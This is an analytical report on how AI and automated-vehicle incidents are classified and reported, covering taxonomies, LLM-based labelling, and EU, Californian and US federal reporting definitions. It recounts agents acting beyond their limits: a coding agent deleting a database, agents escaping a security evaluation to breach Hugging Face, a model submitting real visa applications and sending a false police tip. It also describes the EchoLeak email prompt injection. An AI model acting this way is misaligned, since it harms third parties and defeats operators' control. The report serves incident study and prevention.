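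The public learned of the remote drivers only in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash narratives. NHTSA's form has a field for the type of driver or operator, but Electrek (2026) found that Tesla first entered a remote operator there after a third such crash, in Houston. In all its other reports, Tesla had left the field blank or listed someone in the car. Listing the safety monitor wouldn't exactly be false, since one was in the car, but it would hide the fact that a remote operator was steering.

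The level can also understate how much the system was doing. If the driver of a Level 2 car falls asleep, the system may be driving unsupervised, which it wasn't designed to do.

| Event | Designed level | Who was driving at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Another car hits a stationary Waymo | Level 4 | The system |
| Tesla robotaxi hits a fence | ADS | A remote operator |
| Level 2 car crashes while its driver sleeps (invented example) | Level 2 | The system, unsupervised |
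| Level 2 system refuses to switch on and the driver crashes (invented example) | Level 2 | The driver |

All four could count as "engaged" under NHTSA's rule. The level of automation and the engagement status don't distinguish them, yet they need different remedies. Better training for remote operators might have prevented the fence crash, while a camera that checks whether the driver is awake might prevent the third.

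The designed level is still worth recording. It shows what the driver was supposed to be doing, and without it nobody could see that the sleeping driver was misusing the system. It also shouldn't need recoding when a new product arrives. Because it describes the product rather than the incident, a database could store it once for each version of a product and link it to the incident. That would require the version to be public, but it is one of the answers that companies can ask to withhold. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from redacted records.

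The incident record should then describe what the system and the person were each doing, who had control when the harm occurred and, if control changed hands, when and why. Without those details, the fence crash would look like a simple human error, although it began when an automated car got stuck. Similarly, a coding agent might stall halfway through a database change, and an engineer might take over and delete the wrong table. Scales of autonomy for software agents need to separate that case from one in which the agent deletes the table itself.

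NHTSA's 30-second window would not work for agents. An agent can write a faulty script on Monday that deletes customer data on Friday, long after the agent has stopped running. A rule for agents would have to require incident reports to trace the chain of actions that led to the harm, however long it took, and record who took or approved each one.

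## The AI Incident Database: several taxonomies over one set of incidents

The AI Incident Database has no official classification, whereas NHTSA sorts every crash by one engineering standard. The database's editors maintain the incident records, and outside organisations contribute taxonomies and take responsibility for the labels. McGregor (2021) explains in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that the database works this way because people can reasonably classify the same incident differently.

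The database's founders also left incidents untitled at first, because descriptions change as people learn more, and companies and non-profits would have struggled to agree on them. Instead, as *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) explains, a number links all the reports of an incident. Incidents now have titles too, but researchers still cite them by number.

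This separation lets a contributor revise or abandon a taxonomy without changing the incident records. One taxonomy could attribute the PocketOS deletion to the model and another to the access token, and readers could see both. The drawback is that nobody has to label every incident. The first contributor was Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to McGregor, it labelled every incident in the database at the time, but the archive soon grew beyond the incidents CSET had labelled.

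*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that, of more than 750 incidents, 214 had labels from CSET's second edition and 188 had labels from the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF). On a project page opened in 2023, CSET puts its own total at nearly 300 and says it has stopped annotating. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page shows machine-made labels for 988 incidents.

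| Taxonomy | Main subject | Labelled by | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, first edition | Harm, severity and the system | People | 100 |
| CSET, second edition | Tangible and intangible harm | People | 214 (nearly 300 by CSET's count) |
| GMF | Technical causes | People | 188 |
| MIT | Cause and type of risk | A language model | 988 |

Incidents now arrive faster than people can label them. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists new incidents numbered 1471 to 1618 in its roundup for May to July, which is about 148 in three months, or half as many as CSET labelled in two years. The database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) favours contributors who will maintain a taxonomy and keep applying it. It also calls for a unique identifier for each category and, ideally, a way to map the taxonomy to others.

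### What CSET changed in its second edition

The first edition gave each incident one overall severity grade. On the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, "moderate" covers both injuries and near-injuries, and "severe" covers a small number of deaths or near-deaths. A rise in severe incidents could therefore mean more deaths or more near-deaths. A separate field was meant to distinguish actual harm from near misses, but annotators often couldn't tell whether harm had occurred.

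*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) explains how CSET used that experience to redesign the taxonomy. The second edition has no overall severity grade, but annotators record how many people died or were injured. The paper leaves measures of severity and spread for later work.

The main change was to separate tangible harm from intangible harm. A third party can observe and verify tangible harm, such as an injury, a financial loss or property damage. Intangible harm includes discrimination, hate speech and violations of rights. Annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, an automated camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people might call that a disappointment for viewers, while others might say the fans or the referee suffered emotional harm.

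CSET also broke its definition of AI harm into four elements: somebody or something experiences harm or potential harm, and there is a direct link to the behaviour of an AI system. Annotators answer questions about each element separately. A driverless train that hit a wall in Delhi fails the test because staff hadn't set the brakes after a maintenance check, so the AI wasn't responsible. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page gives counts both for all the labelled incidents and for those that meet the definition:

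| Sector | All labelled incidents | Incidents that meet CSET's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 |
| Wholesale and retail | 20 | 13 |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 |
| Education | 15 | 6 |

The stricter definition removes 60 percent of the education incidents but only two law enforcement incidents, so law enforcement moves ahead of retail. Publishing both counts is an easy way to show readers how much the counts depend on the definition.

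For tangible harm, the second edition distinguishes harm events, near misses and issues. If a self-driving car fails to detect a red light, the failure is a harm event if the car injures a pedestrian, a near miss if the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, and an issue if the junction is empty, because the same fault could hurt someone later. CSET doesn't make this distinction for intangible harm, because the line is less clear and press reports often lack the detail needed to draw it. That seems sensible, but it means the intangible category mixes actual and potential harm.

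Autonomy is a supplementary question that isn't used to determine whether harm occurred. The first edition had high, medium and low levels. The second has three numbered levels, with level 1 the most autonomous, whereas SAE's driving levels increase with autonomy. At level 1, the system operates without simultaneous human oversight. At level 2, a person watches the system and can override it in real time. At level 3, the system makes suggestions and a person chooses whether to act on them.

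These definitions don't depend on the technology, so they should last, but fast agents make level 2 hard to apply. Even someone watching the nine-second PocketOS deletion might not have been able to stop it. The field has no labels for recent agent incidents because CSET stopped annotating in June 2024. Repositories also generally omit fields designed for agents.

Some of the guidance has also aged. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page has a question about whether the AI was interacting with another AI, with a note that this "happens very rarely". The question is still useful, but the note could discourage a coder from looking for such interactions in 2026, when agents often delegate work to other agents.

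Two people labelled each incident independently before a peer review. Paeth and colleagues say that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement without eliminating it, but they don't report a kappa statistic.

### Two ways to classify causes

GMF covers the system's goal, the method behind it and the technical failure. For example, an incident might involve face recognition, a neural network and biased training data. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential" and save the relevant report text and their reasoning. Someone with better evidence can later upgrade a label from potential to known, or reject it. In the PocketOS case, an annotator could mark the deletion as known and the model's misreading of its task as potential.

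GMF works less well when nothing technical failed. For example, someone who makes a deepfake to deceive voters may be using a system that works as designed. GMF is also harder to apply to long incidents, since a developer may replace the model or add safeguards partway through.

The MIT causal taxonomy is much simpler, with three fields: whether a human or an AI caused the event, whether it happened before or after deployment, and whether it was intentional. A separate domain taxonomy covers the type of risk, such as misinformation or malicious use. MIT researchers designed both taxonomies to organise risks described in research papers, and some categories fit incidents poorly.

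Of the 988 incidents with these labels in the database, 958 (97 percent) are "post-deployment", so the field does little to distinguish incidents. Similarly, 253 of the 261 incidents in the domain for AI safety, failures and limitations are in the subdomain "lack of capability or robustness". That subdomain includes the PocketOS incident, but it could also include a chatbot's arithmetic error.

### Dates, repeated events and harm to society

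Paeth and colleagues describe several problems that no taxonomy can fully solve. One is that some incidents have no clear date. Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It isn't clear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. CSET's rule is to use the earliest date and mark it if it is an estimate. This makes coding more consistent, but it counts years of harm under the year the harm began.

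Another problem is that repeated events could swamp the database, for example if a translation tool made the same offensive mistake for thousands of people and each case got a separate record. Paeth and colleagues describe an earlier proposal to treat such events as "variants", which involve the same causes and systems as a known incident and produce similar harms. This would suit agents well, since one bug in a coding tool could delete files for hundreds of customers. A single record with a count of variants would show the scale without making the bug look like hundreds of unrelated failures.

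Software can help find duplicates. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pools records from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. It groups records that have similar descriptions and are dated within 45 days of each other, then uses a language model to identify which ones describe the same incident. Similar but separate incidents are not merged. The 45-day window is much longer than the OECD's four-day window, but it could still miss duplicates when a story takes months to emerge.

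Some harms are spread across so many people that nobody can identify a victim. In one incident in the database, YouTube's recommendation system reportedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to say whether any one viewer was harmed, though the effect on public life could be serious. The editors include such incidents but find them among the hardest to analyse and compare.

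A missing fact may be unavailable, as when a company knows which model it used but declines to say, or unattainable, as when someone has destroyed the logs. The two call for different responses, as do "not reported" and "unknown" locations in aviation records. A regulator could demand the model's name, but a reporting law could not recover the logs.

### How the MIT AI Incident Tracker works

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label the database's incidents. Simon Mylius, who built it, told TIME in January 2026 that the database's lack of a comprehensive structure made trends very hard to see. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker covers 1,600 incidents, far more than any set of human labels covers.

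*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the process. In the first call, the model reads all the reports of an incident, summarises them, lists the harms and assigns the MIT labels. In the second, it rates the severity of the harms using only the structured list, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. The model also writes a short justification for each decision, so a person can check how it reached a strange answer.

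According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the severity scale now has 13 types of harm, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Ten types, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy, are based on CSET's work. The MIT team added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's knowledge and beliefs), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The scale excludes harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

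"Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a trivial financial loss, no loss at all, and a loss that no journalist mentioned can receive the same rating. The tracker would be more useful with "not applicable" and "unknown" ratings, which are meant to separate these cases.

The tracker distinguishes between harms that sources report and those the model infers. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes an export from 10 June 2026 with 1,498 incidents. The export has separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred severity for each of the ten types of harm covered at the time, along with notes on missing information and a confidence column. According to Mylius, the confidence rating applies to the analysis of the whole incident, as in VERIS, and not to each label.

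### Agreement with human experts

According to Mylius, early spot checks suggested that about 20 percent of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's. The best evidence so far is a small pilot in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two experts independently classified ten incidents using only the database's reports, then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. The team compared eight language models' classifications with those labels.

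For severity, the team used quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises disagreements by the square of the distance between ratings. A three-level disagreement therefore counts nine times as much as a one-level disagreement.

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed penalty / penalty expected by chance)

The two experts scored only 0.31 on severity, so their penalty was 69 percent of what chance would produce. They scored 0.56 on the risk level under the EU AI Act. Several models matched or beat the experts' severity score, but that isn't a demanding standard because the experts often disagreed. The severity score is also less reliable than its 100 ratings suggest, because they all come from the same ten incidents.

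The comparison also favours the models, because the human score is the two experts' agreement with each other, while a model's score is its agreement with the labels the experts settled on together. Suppose the experts agree on six of ten incidents, and the final label always matches at least one of them. On average, each expert agrees with eight of the ten final labels. A model that matches seven would beat the reported human score of six but do worse than the average expert on the same test. A fairer comparison would score a model and a third expert against the same consensus labels.

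The models' success on the causal taxonomy is also weak evidence, because the team measured the share of exact matches without correcting for chance. Going by the 988 labelled incidents in the database, a program that always answered "AI", "post-deployment" and "unintentional" would be correct about 75 percent of the time. The PocketOS record has these same three labels.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, because it measures agreement between individual raters throughout. On incidents involving injuries from automated vehicles, the average kappa was 0.69 between the model and a person and 0.56 between two people. On chatbot incidents, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. But each average covers at most six pairs of raters, and one perfect score may have come from a rater seeing the model's answers. The model classified each incident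 only once, so the study doesn't show whether it would give the same answers again.

Results vary with the classification task. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a model identified the work tasks involved in each incident. Its agreement with human judgements was "substantial" on the usual scale but below the study's human reference level. A repository should therefore test each field separately. None of these studies tested failure locus or blast radius for agent incidents, and the MIT pilot predates the tracker's three new types of harm.

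### Reclassifying the whole archive

Classifying incidents with a model makes it much easier to revise categories. The tracker needs two model calls per incident, or 3,200 calls for 1,600 incidents. If editors add a category for coding agents, a model can reread every report and look for earlier cases filed under "other". Mylius gives this as one of the main reasons for automating the work. The MIT team plans to reclassify the full archive with a new model and revised instructions.

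If a 2016 article doesn't mention whether a person approved a trade, a model classifying the incident in 2026 should record "unknown". But it may fill in details from its training data that the reports lack. The MIT team told its human reviewers to ignore outside knowledge, but it is harder to check that a model has done so. Records of famous incidents could therefore look more complete than those of obscure ones.

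Changing the model or its instructions can also change the labels, and the same model can label an incident differently from one run to the next. In the pilot, the team ran each model three times on the same incidents. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistent 94 percent of the time on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was consistent 69 percent of the time. If those rates held for a typical field across 1,600 incidents, roughly 100 labels would be unstable with Opus and 500 with Haiku. Random changes might largely cancel out in the totals, but they could still distort the count for a small category.

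A new model can also introduce a consistent bias, such as a slightly stricter threshold for "severe". This matters less if the model relabels the whole archive, because every year's figures shift in the same direction and remain comparable. If it labels only new incidents, the change will look like a trend. Mylius's original pipeline used "the latest version" of Claude Sonnet, so the classifier could change whenever Anthropic released a new one.

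Instructions also affect how well models classify incidents. On the EU AI Act categories, four of the eight models initially did worse than chance. The team had Opus 4.6 review the errors and suggest five clarifications to the instructions, then tested these separately and together. With all five, Opus matched or exceeded the human score on every taxonomy. However, the team developed and tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so the clarifications may work less well on others. The team plans to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for future tests.

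The MIT labels attribute 283 of 988 incidents (29 percent) to malicious actors in the database's copy, and 567 of 1,498 (38 percent) in the June 2026 export. Scams and deepfakes may well have become more common, but a change in the labelling model or its instructions could also have moved older incidents into the category. Comparing the two labels for each incident that appears in both sets would show how much of the increase came from relabelling.

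Old labels therefore need to remain available after a reclassification. Giudici and colleagues calculated how concentrated each type of harm was from the June export, and nobody could reproduce their results if the tracker replaced those ratings without keeping a copy. Each label should include the versions of the taxonomy and the instructions, as well as the model. Changing one of these at a time would show which caused a shift in the labels. Testing every new classifier on the same fixed set of human-coded incidents would also help.

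Comparing labels from several models is another way to find doubtful ones. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three models classify 6,639 incidents independently and used their agreement as a measure of confidence. Humans checked only the security records, which read like engineering notes, and not the 342 records based on news summaries, the kind of evidence the AI Incident Database mostly relies on. Models can also agree because they make the same mistake. Still, human reviewers could start with the incidents on which the models disagree, then check a random sample of the rest for shared mistakes.

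## Government reporting forms for AI incidents

The MIT tracker can label only what its sources contain. A government can require companies to supply facts that journalists rarely have, such as the contents of an agent's logs and who approved its actions. But companies have to fill in a reporting form only for events that meet the legal definitions, which leave out many of the agent incidents of 2026.

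There is also little agreement on what a report should contain. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) warn that transparency efforts will be unreliable until someone develops standards for incident reports. The OECD intends its 2025 common reporting framework to be a global benchmark. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Dixon and Frase (2025) proposed five components for a mandatory report: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context. An agency could record an agent's autonomy under technical data or context, but free-text answers would be hard to count.

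### Which events the laws cover

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 gives companies two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

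California's law, SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. It defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
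- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

As worded, the first item does not require a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights until someone is hurt. Only the deception item covers an event that has harmed nobody.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to report it to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 with a 72-hour limit and essentially the same definition of an incident as California's, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). An earlier version of New York's act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious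 injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. New York's switch to California's definition makes the states' figures much easier to combine, but it also means the states will miss the same events.

Three federal agencies published a voluntary definition in October 2026, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies are the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and "super intelligence" (SI) is the Trump administration's term for AI. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The definitions compare as follows on the five matters that an agent record most needs to cover:

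| | OECD incident | EU serious incident | California critical safety incident | US federal control incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No test | No test | Only as loss of control | Nobody instructed the action |
| Cause | Development, use or malfunction of AI | An incident or malfunction of an AI system | Access to weights, loss of control, deception or a catastrophic risk | An agent's actions compromise its operator's controls |
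| Deliberate misuse | No test | No test | Unauthorised access to weights, if someone is hurt | Ruled out as the primary cause |
| Extent of harm | Any harm on a list | Mostly death or serious harm | Death, injury or catastrophe, except for deception | None needed |
| Certainty | No grades | No grades | No grades | No grades |

These definitions classify the PocketOS deletion differently. It was an incident under the OECD's definition if lost data counts as harm to property. The EU's definition requires serious harm, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a 30-hour outage, documented mostly by the victim, qualifies. It wasn't a critical safety incident under California's definition, because nobody was hurt and nothing suggests the agent deceived its developer in a way that increased catastrophic risk. It was probably a control incident, if deleting the database broke a limit the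 operator had at least implied.

Even if the deletion had been reportable in California, the developer of the frontier model would have had to report it, not PocketOS, which had much better access to the evidence. Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend along the whole supply chain, partly because developers can't observe what happens to a model once someone downloads it. They also criticise laws that apply to models based on the computing power used in training. A small model with access to a company's bank account could do more damage than a larger one without it, so they suggest criteria based on autonomy, tools and the setting in which the system operates.

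### Why the Hugging Face breach did not qualify

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said the breach didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

That conclusion is understandable given the law's wording. The breach led to no death or injury, which rules out two of the four items, and a break-in at one company is far from a catastrophe. The deception item comes closest. Its exemption covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was running a security evaluation, so the exemption might not apply. But someone would still have to show, in only 15 days, that the agents had deceived OpenAI, not just Hugging Face, and that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic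 risk.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed an earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in favour of a narrower one. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the breach.

In Europe, OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta say it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach, since it arguably caused none of the harms in the EU's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission's non-binding guidance says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. A company that follows the guidance will report more incidents than one that follows only the text of the AI Act, even if their agents behave identically.

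According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), California passed SB 53 largely to produce evidence for later policies. So far the law is doing this badly, at least for agents. As of late November 2026, no breakout, meaning an agent's escape from the environment meant to contain it, had clearly met the reporting threshold. If California counted only the incidents that developers had to report, its total for 2026 could be close to zero, and someone reading it in 2030 might think that few incidents had occurred.

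Lowering the reporting threshold would help, but counts from before and after the change would not be comparable, as happened when the FAA broadened its definition of a runway incursion. States could reduce this problem by accepting voluntary reports now and recording which rule, if any, required each one. If the law changed, analysts could then pick out the reports that the old law would have required. Singer and colleagues note that California still has to decide how to triage the incident information it receives, so there is time to add a field for the rule.

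### Anthropic's visa applications

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 applications for US visas. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It sent one application in May and 19 in August, all incomplete. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

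The incident did very little harm and doesn't seem to meet the EU's or California's definition, but it is useful to anyone who runs or tests agents. The model had a legitimate task and no attacker was involved, yet a broken web page was enough to send it from a practice environment into a real government process. The same sequence could have done much more harm if the practice form had been for a bank transfer. Remedies among the practices from NIST, NSA and CISA include restricting an agent's network access to an approved list and giving it instructions that clearly state the limits of its task. Anthropic has since revised its evaluation process, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

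The case also shows why a form should record what happened separately from how it is classified. The White House task force on AI called Anthropic's incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Fraud normally requires an intention to deceive, but Hoefer's account suggests that the model was trying to finish its task. Two coders with the same facts might well disagree about intent, but they should easily agree that the model submitted real forms without being instructed to.

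A form needs at least three dates: when the incident happened, when the company discovered it and when the company reported it. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that Anthropic found the applications in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. The gap was at least eight days, which may be within California's 15-day limit but is well over New York's 72 hours. Neither limit applied, but even a strict limit that runs from discovery would not have shortened the four months in which nobody noticed the May application.

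Another Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. A reader given only the dates of the incident and the report couldn't tell that most of the delay was in detection. Better monitoring would address slow detection, but if the notification were slow, the remedy would be a stricter deadline or a company that takes the existing one more seriously.

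### The US federal system

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts, but the White House has been pressing them to do so. On 9 October, after Anthropic's disclosure, the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that immediate disclosure of incidents was "not optional" for AI companies. They didn't say what would happen to a company that didn't disclose an incident.

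On 15 October the task force held its first formal meeting and started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting didn't discuss new laws or rules. In an interview for The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, Michael mentioned export controls as a way to pressure companies that don't cooperate.

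The three agencies published their practices the next day. Their definition of a control incident fills a gap because it covers agents that cause trouble without an attacker, during training and testing as well as in use, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The agencies distinguish control incidents, which originate in the AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or information. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers, but an unauthorised payment by an agent may be only a control incident.

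NIST was already considering AI's role in security incidents in May 2026. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) distinguished AI as a victim or target from AI as a deceiver, for example in a more convincing phishing message. A field for AI's role, with "source" as another value, would probably stay useful because it doesn't depend on how the technology works.

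The federal definition makes less sense as a boundary for a database. If an attacker plants instructions on a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the event isn't a control incident. The state-linked espionage campaign that used Claude Code would also be left out, because people directed the agent. The distinction matters for prevention, but a company may not discover the planted instructions until weeks later. A database limited to control incidents would then have to drop the record, and it could never show what share of agent incidents involve an attacker. A better database would accept both kinds of incident and record adversary presence as "yes", "no" or "unknown", in a field that can be changed later.

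Severity will also be hard to compare, because NIST, NSA and CISA tell each organisation to set up its own severity scoring. They list severity scores as future work. Until there is a common scale, a description of the damage will be more useful than a company's own score.

At a meeting on 12 November, task force officials urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for at least 12 months, according to an unnamed official in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). Their reason was that the threat of action might discourage companies from sharing information. This was a sharp change in the administration's tone after the October warnings, but a sensible one if the aim is to learn about incidents. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what engineers knew and which safeguards failed is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is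 to anyone trying to prevent a repeat.

Liability relief could protect companies from penalties they deserve. Limiting the relief to prompt and honest reports would reduce that risk. It would also help to record whether relief was in force when each report was filed, since the number of reports could rise when relief begins and fall when it ends without any change in how agents behave.

### Short reports first, fuller reports later

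A detailed form gives better data if the company can fill it in. In the first days after an incident it often can't, so it has to guess, leave blanks or wait. Fischer and Presta report that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it took a month to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation.

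A short first report would suit such a case. It could give the dates, the system, what the agent did, who may be affected, whether the activity has stopped and whether the company has secured the logs. The last item is easy to overlook, but the fuller report depends on those logs. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends specifying what data developers must preserve.

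The fuller report could cover the cause, who approved which actions, any attacker, the final extent of the damage and the evidence for each answer. It needs its own deadline. NHTSA doesn't make companies investigate a crash after their first report, and it expects few updates. If AI companies also rarely updated their first reports, the permanent record would consist of guesses made on the first day.

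An agency should keep the original answers when the fuller report arrives. If 100 first reports record no attacker and 15 are later changed to record one, analysts would know to treat that answer with caution in reports that have no follow-up yet. Overwriting the first answers would destroy this information, and the newest incidents would seem less likely to involve an attacker than older ones.

Requiring two reports means more work for companies and officials. Requiring the second, full report only for incidents above a certain severity would save effort, but the most severe incidents are not always the most informative, as the visa applications show. An agency could also ask for a full report on a small random sample of the rest.

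Companies shouldn't be the only source of incident reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment. If victims could file the same short form, an agency could compare their accounts with the developer's. The federal practices include a channel for affected third parties, but its reports go to the company, not the government.

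### Near misses

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, with independent investigations of the serious ones. The argument is stronger for agents than for most products, because developers test agents in large numbers before release and many warnings appear during that testing. California's law mostly requires reports after someone is injured, so those warnings can go unreported.

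The burden could be considerable, though. NHTSA rejected near-miss reports for cars because of the extra work for companies, and an AI developer may run far more tests than a carmaker has crashes. Sidhu and colleagues note that large numbers of alerts already take up a lot of staff time. If every blocked action led to a report, officials would have little time for the important reports.

Companies would also interpret "near miss" differently. The federal agencies define it as an event that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. Suppose an agent tries to reach a forbidden website and a filter stops it. One company might see a foreseeable risk and report it, while another might decide that the filter worked and not report it. Under the AI Incident Database's rule on near harm, the second company would usually be right. A company that took the definition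 seriously could end up with the worst record because it reported more events.

A workable rule would require individual reports only for observable events, such as an agent getting past at least one control before another control, a person or luck stopped it. Companies could report the rest as totals. If agents tried to reach forbidden sites in 200 of 10,000 test runs, one line giving both numbers would be more useful than 200 separate forms. The total number of runs would also provide the measure of exposure that NHTSA's crash data lacks, which would let officials see whether the rate changed from one model to the next, as long as the tests stayed similar.

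## A framework for where an agent's failure began

An investigator could reasonably blame the PocketOS deletion on the model, the access token or both. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework that, like aviation's HFACS codes, treats an incident as the result of a chain of causes. It sorts these causes into three groups.

### System, context and cognitive errors

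System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one task to the next. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the software that connects the model to users and tools). In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

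Contextual factors are the agent's task, its tools and the information it works with. A request may be vague, a tool may give the agent more access than the job needs, or a web page may contain false or malicious text.

Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent carries out the task. Ezell and colleagues look for them in the agent's output and behaviour, and don't assume that it thinks like a person. They distinguish four kinds, using the example of a coding agent that has to add payments through the company Stripe to a web application:

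- Observation: the agent overlooks an existing part of the code and plans to build a duplicate.
- Understanding: it misunderstands what a subscription is, so it doesn't realise that it needs to write code for recurring charges.
- Decision-making: it creates its own form for card details instead of using Stripe's safer ready-made one.
- Action execution: it writes the code but leaves out adequate error handling.

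It can be hard to tell from the finished code which of these errors occurred. An agent that builds its own card form may have compared that option with using Stripe's form and chosen badly, or it may never have noticed that Stripe offers one, which would be an observation error. A rule about handling card details might fix the first problem, and better access to Stripe's documentation might fix the second.

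One incident can have a factor from each group. In 2024 the AI researcher Buck Shlegeris asked an agent to connect to a desktop computer, then walked away and forgot about it. The agent made further changes that left the computer unusable. The agent's access to the machine was a contextual factor, and going beyond the request was a cognitive error, probably in decision-making. The system factor was scaffolding that let the agent keep running commands with nobody watching. Tighter access, a better model or a confirmation step might each have prevented the damage.

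### What is known about EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. An outsider could send the employee an email with hidden instructions. If Copilot later read the email while answering a question, it could follow those instructions and leak confidential information, without the employee clicking on anything.

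Researchers at Aim Security found the vulnerability in January 2025 and reported it privately. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft deployed a fix in May and that the details became public in June. Microsoft said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Under the rule Kumar and colleagues use, a proof of concept like this is a demonstrated capability, not a realized harm.

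| Group | What public sources establish | What could settle the rest |
|---|---|---|
| System | Copilot's defences let the instructions in and the data out | Documentation of the defences and a record of each change to them |
| Context | An outsider's email reached an assistant with access to private files | Logs of everything Copilot read alongside the email |
| Cognitive error | Copilot followed the hidden instructions | Intermediate prompts and reasoning traces (the model's written reasoning) |

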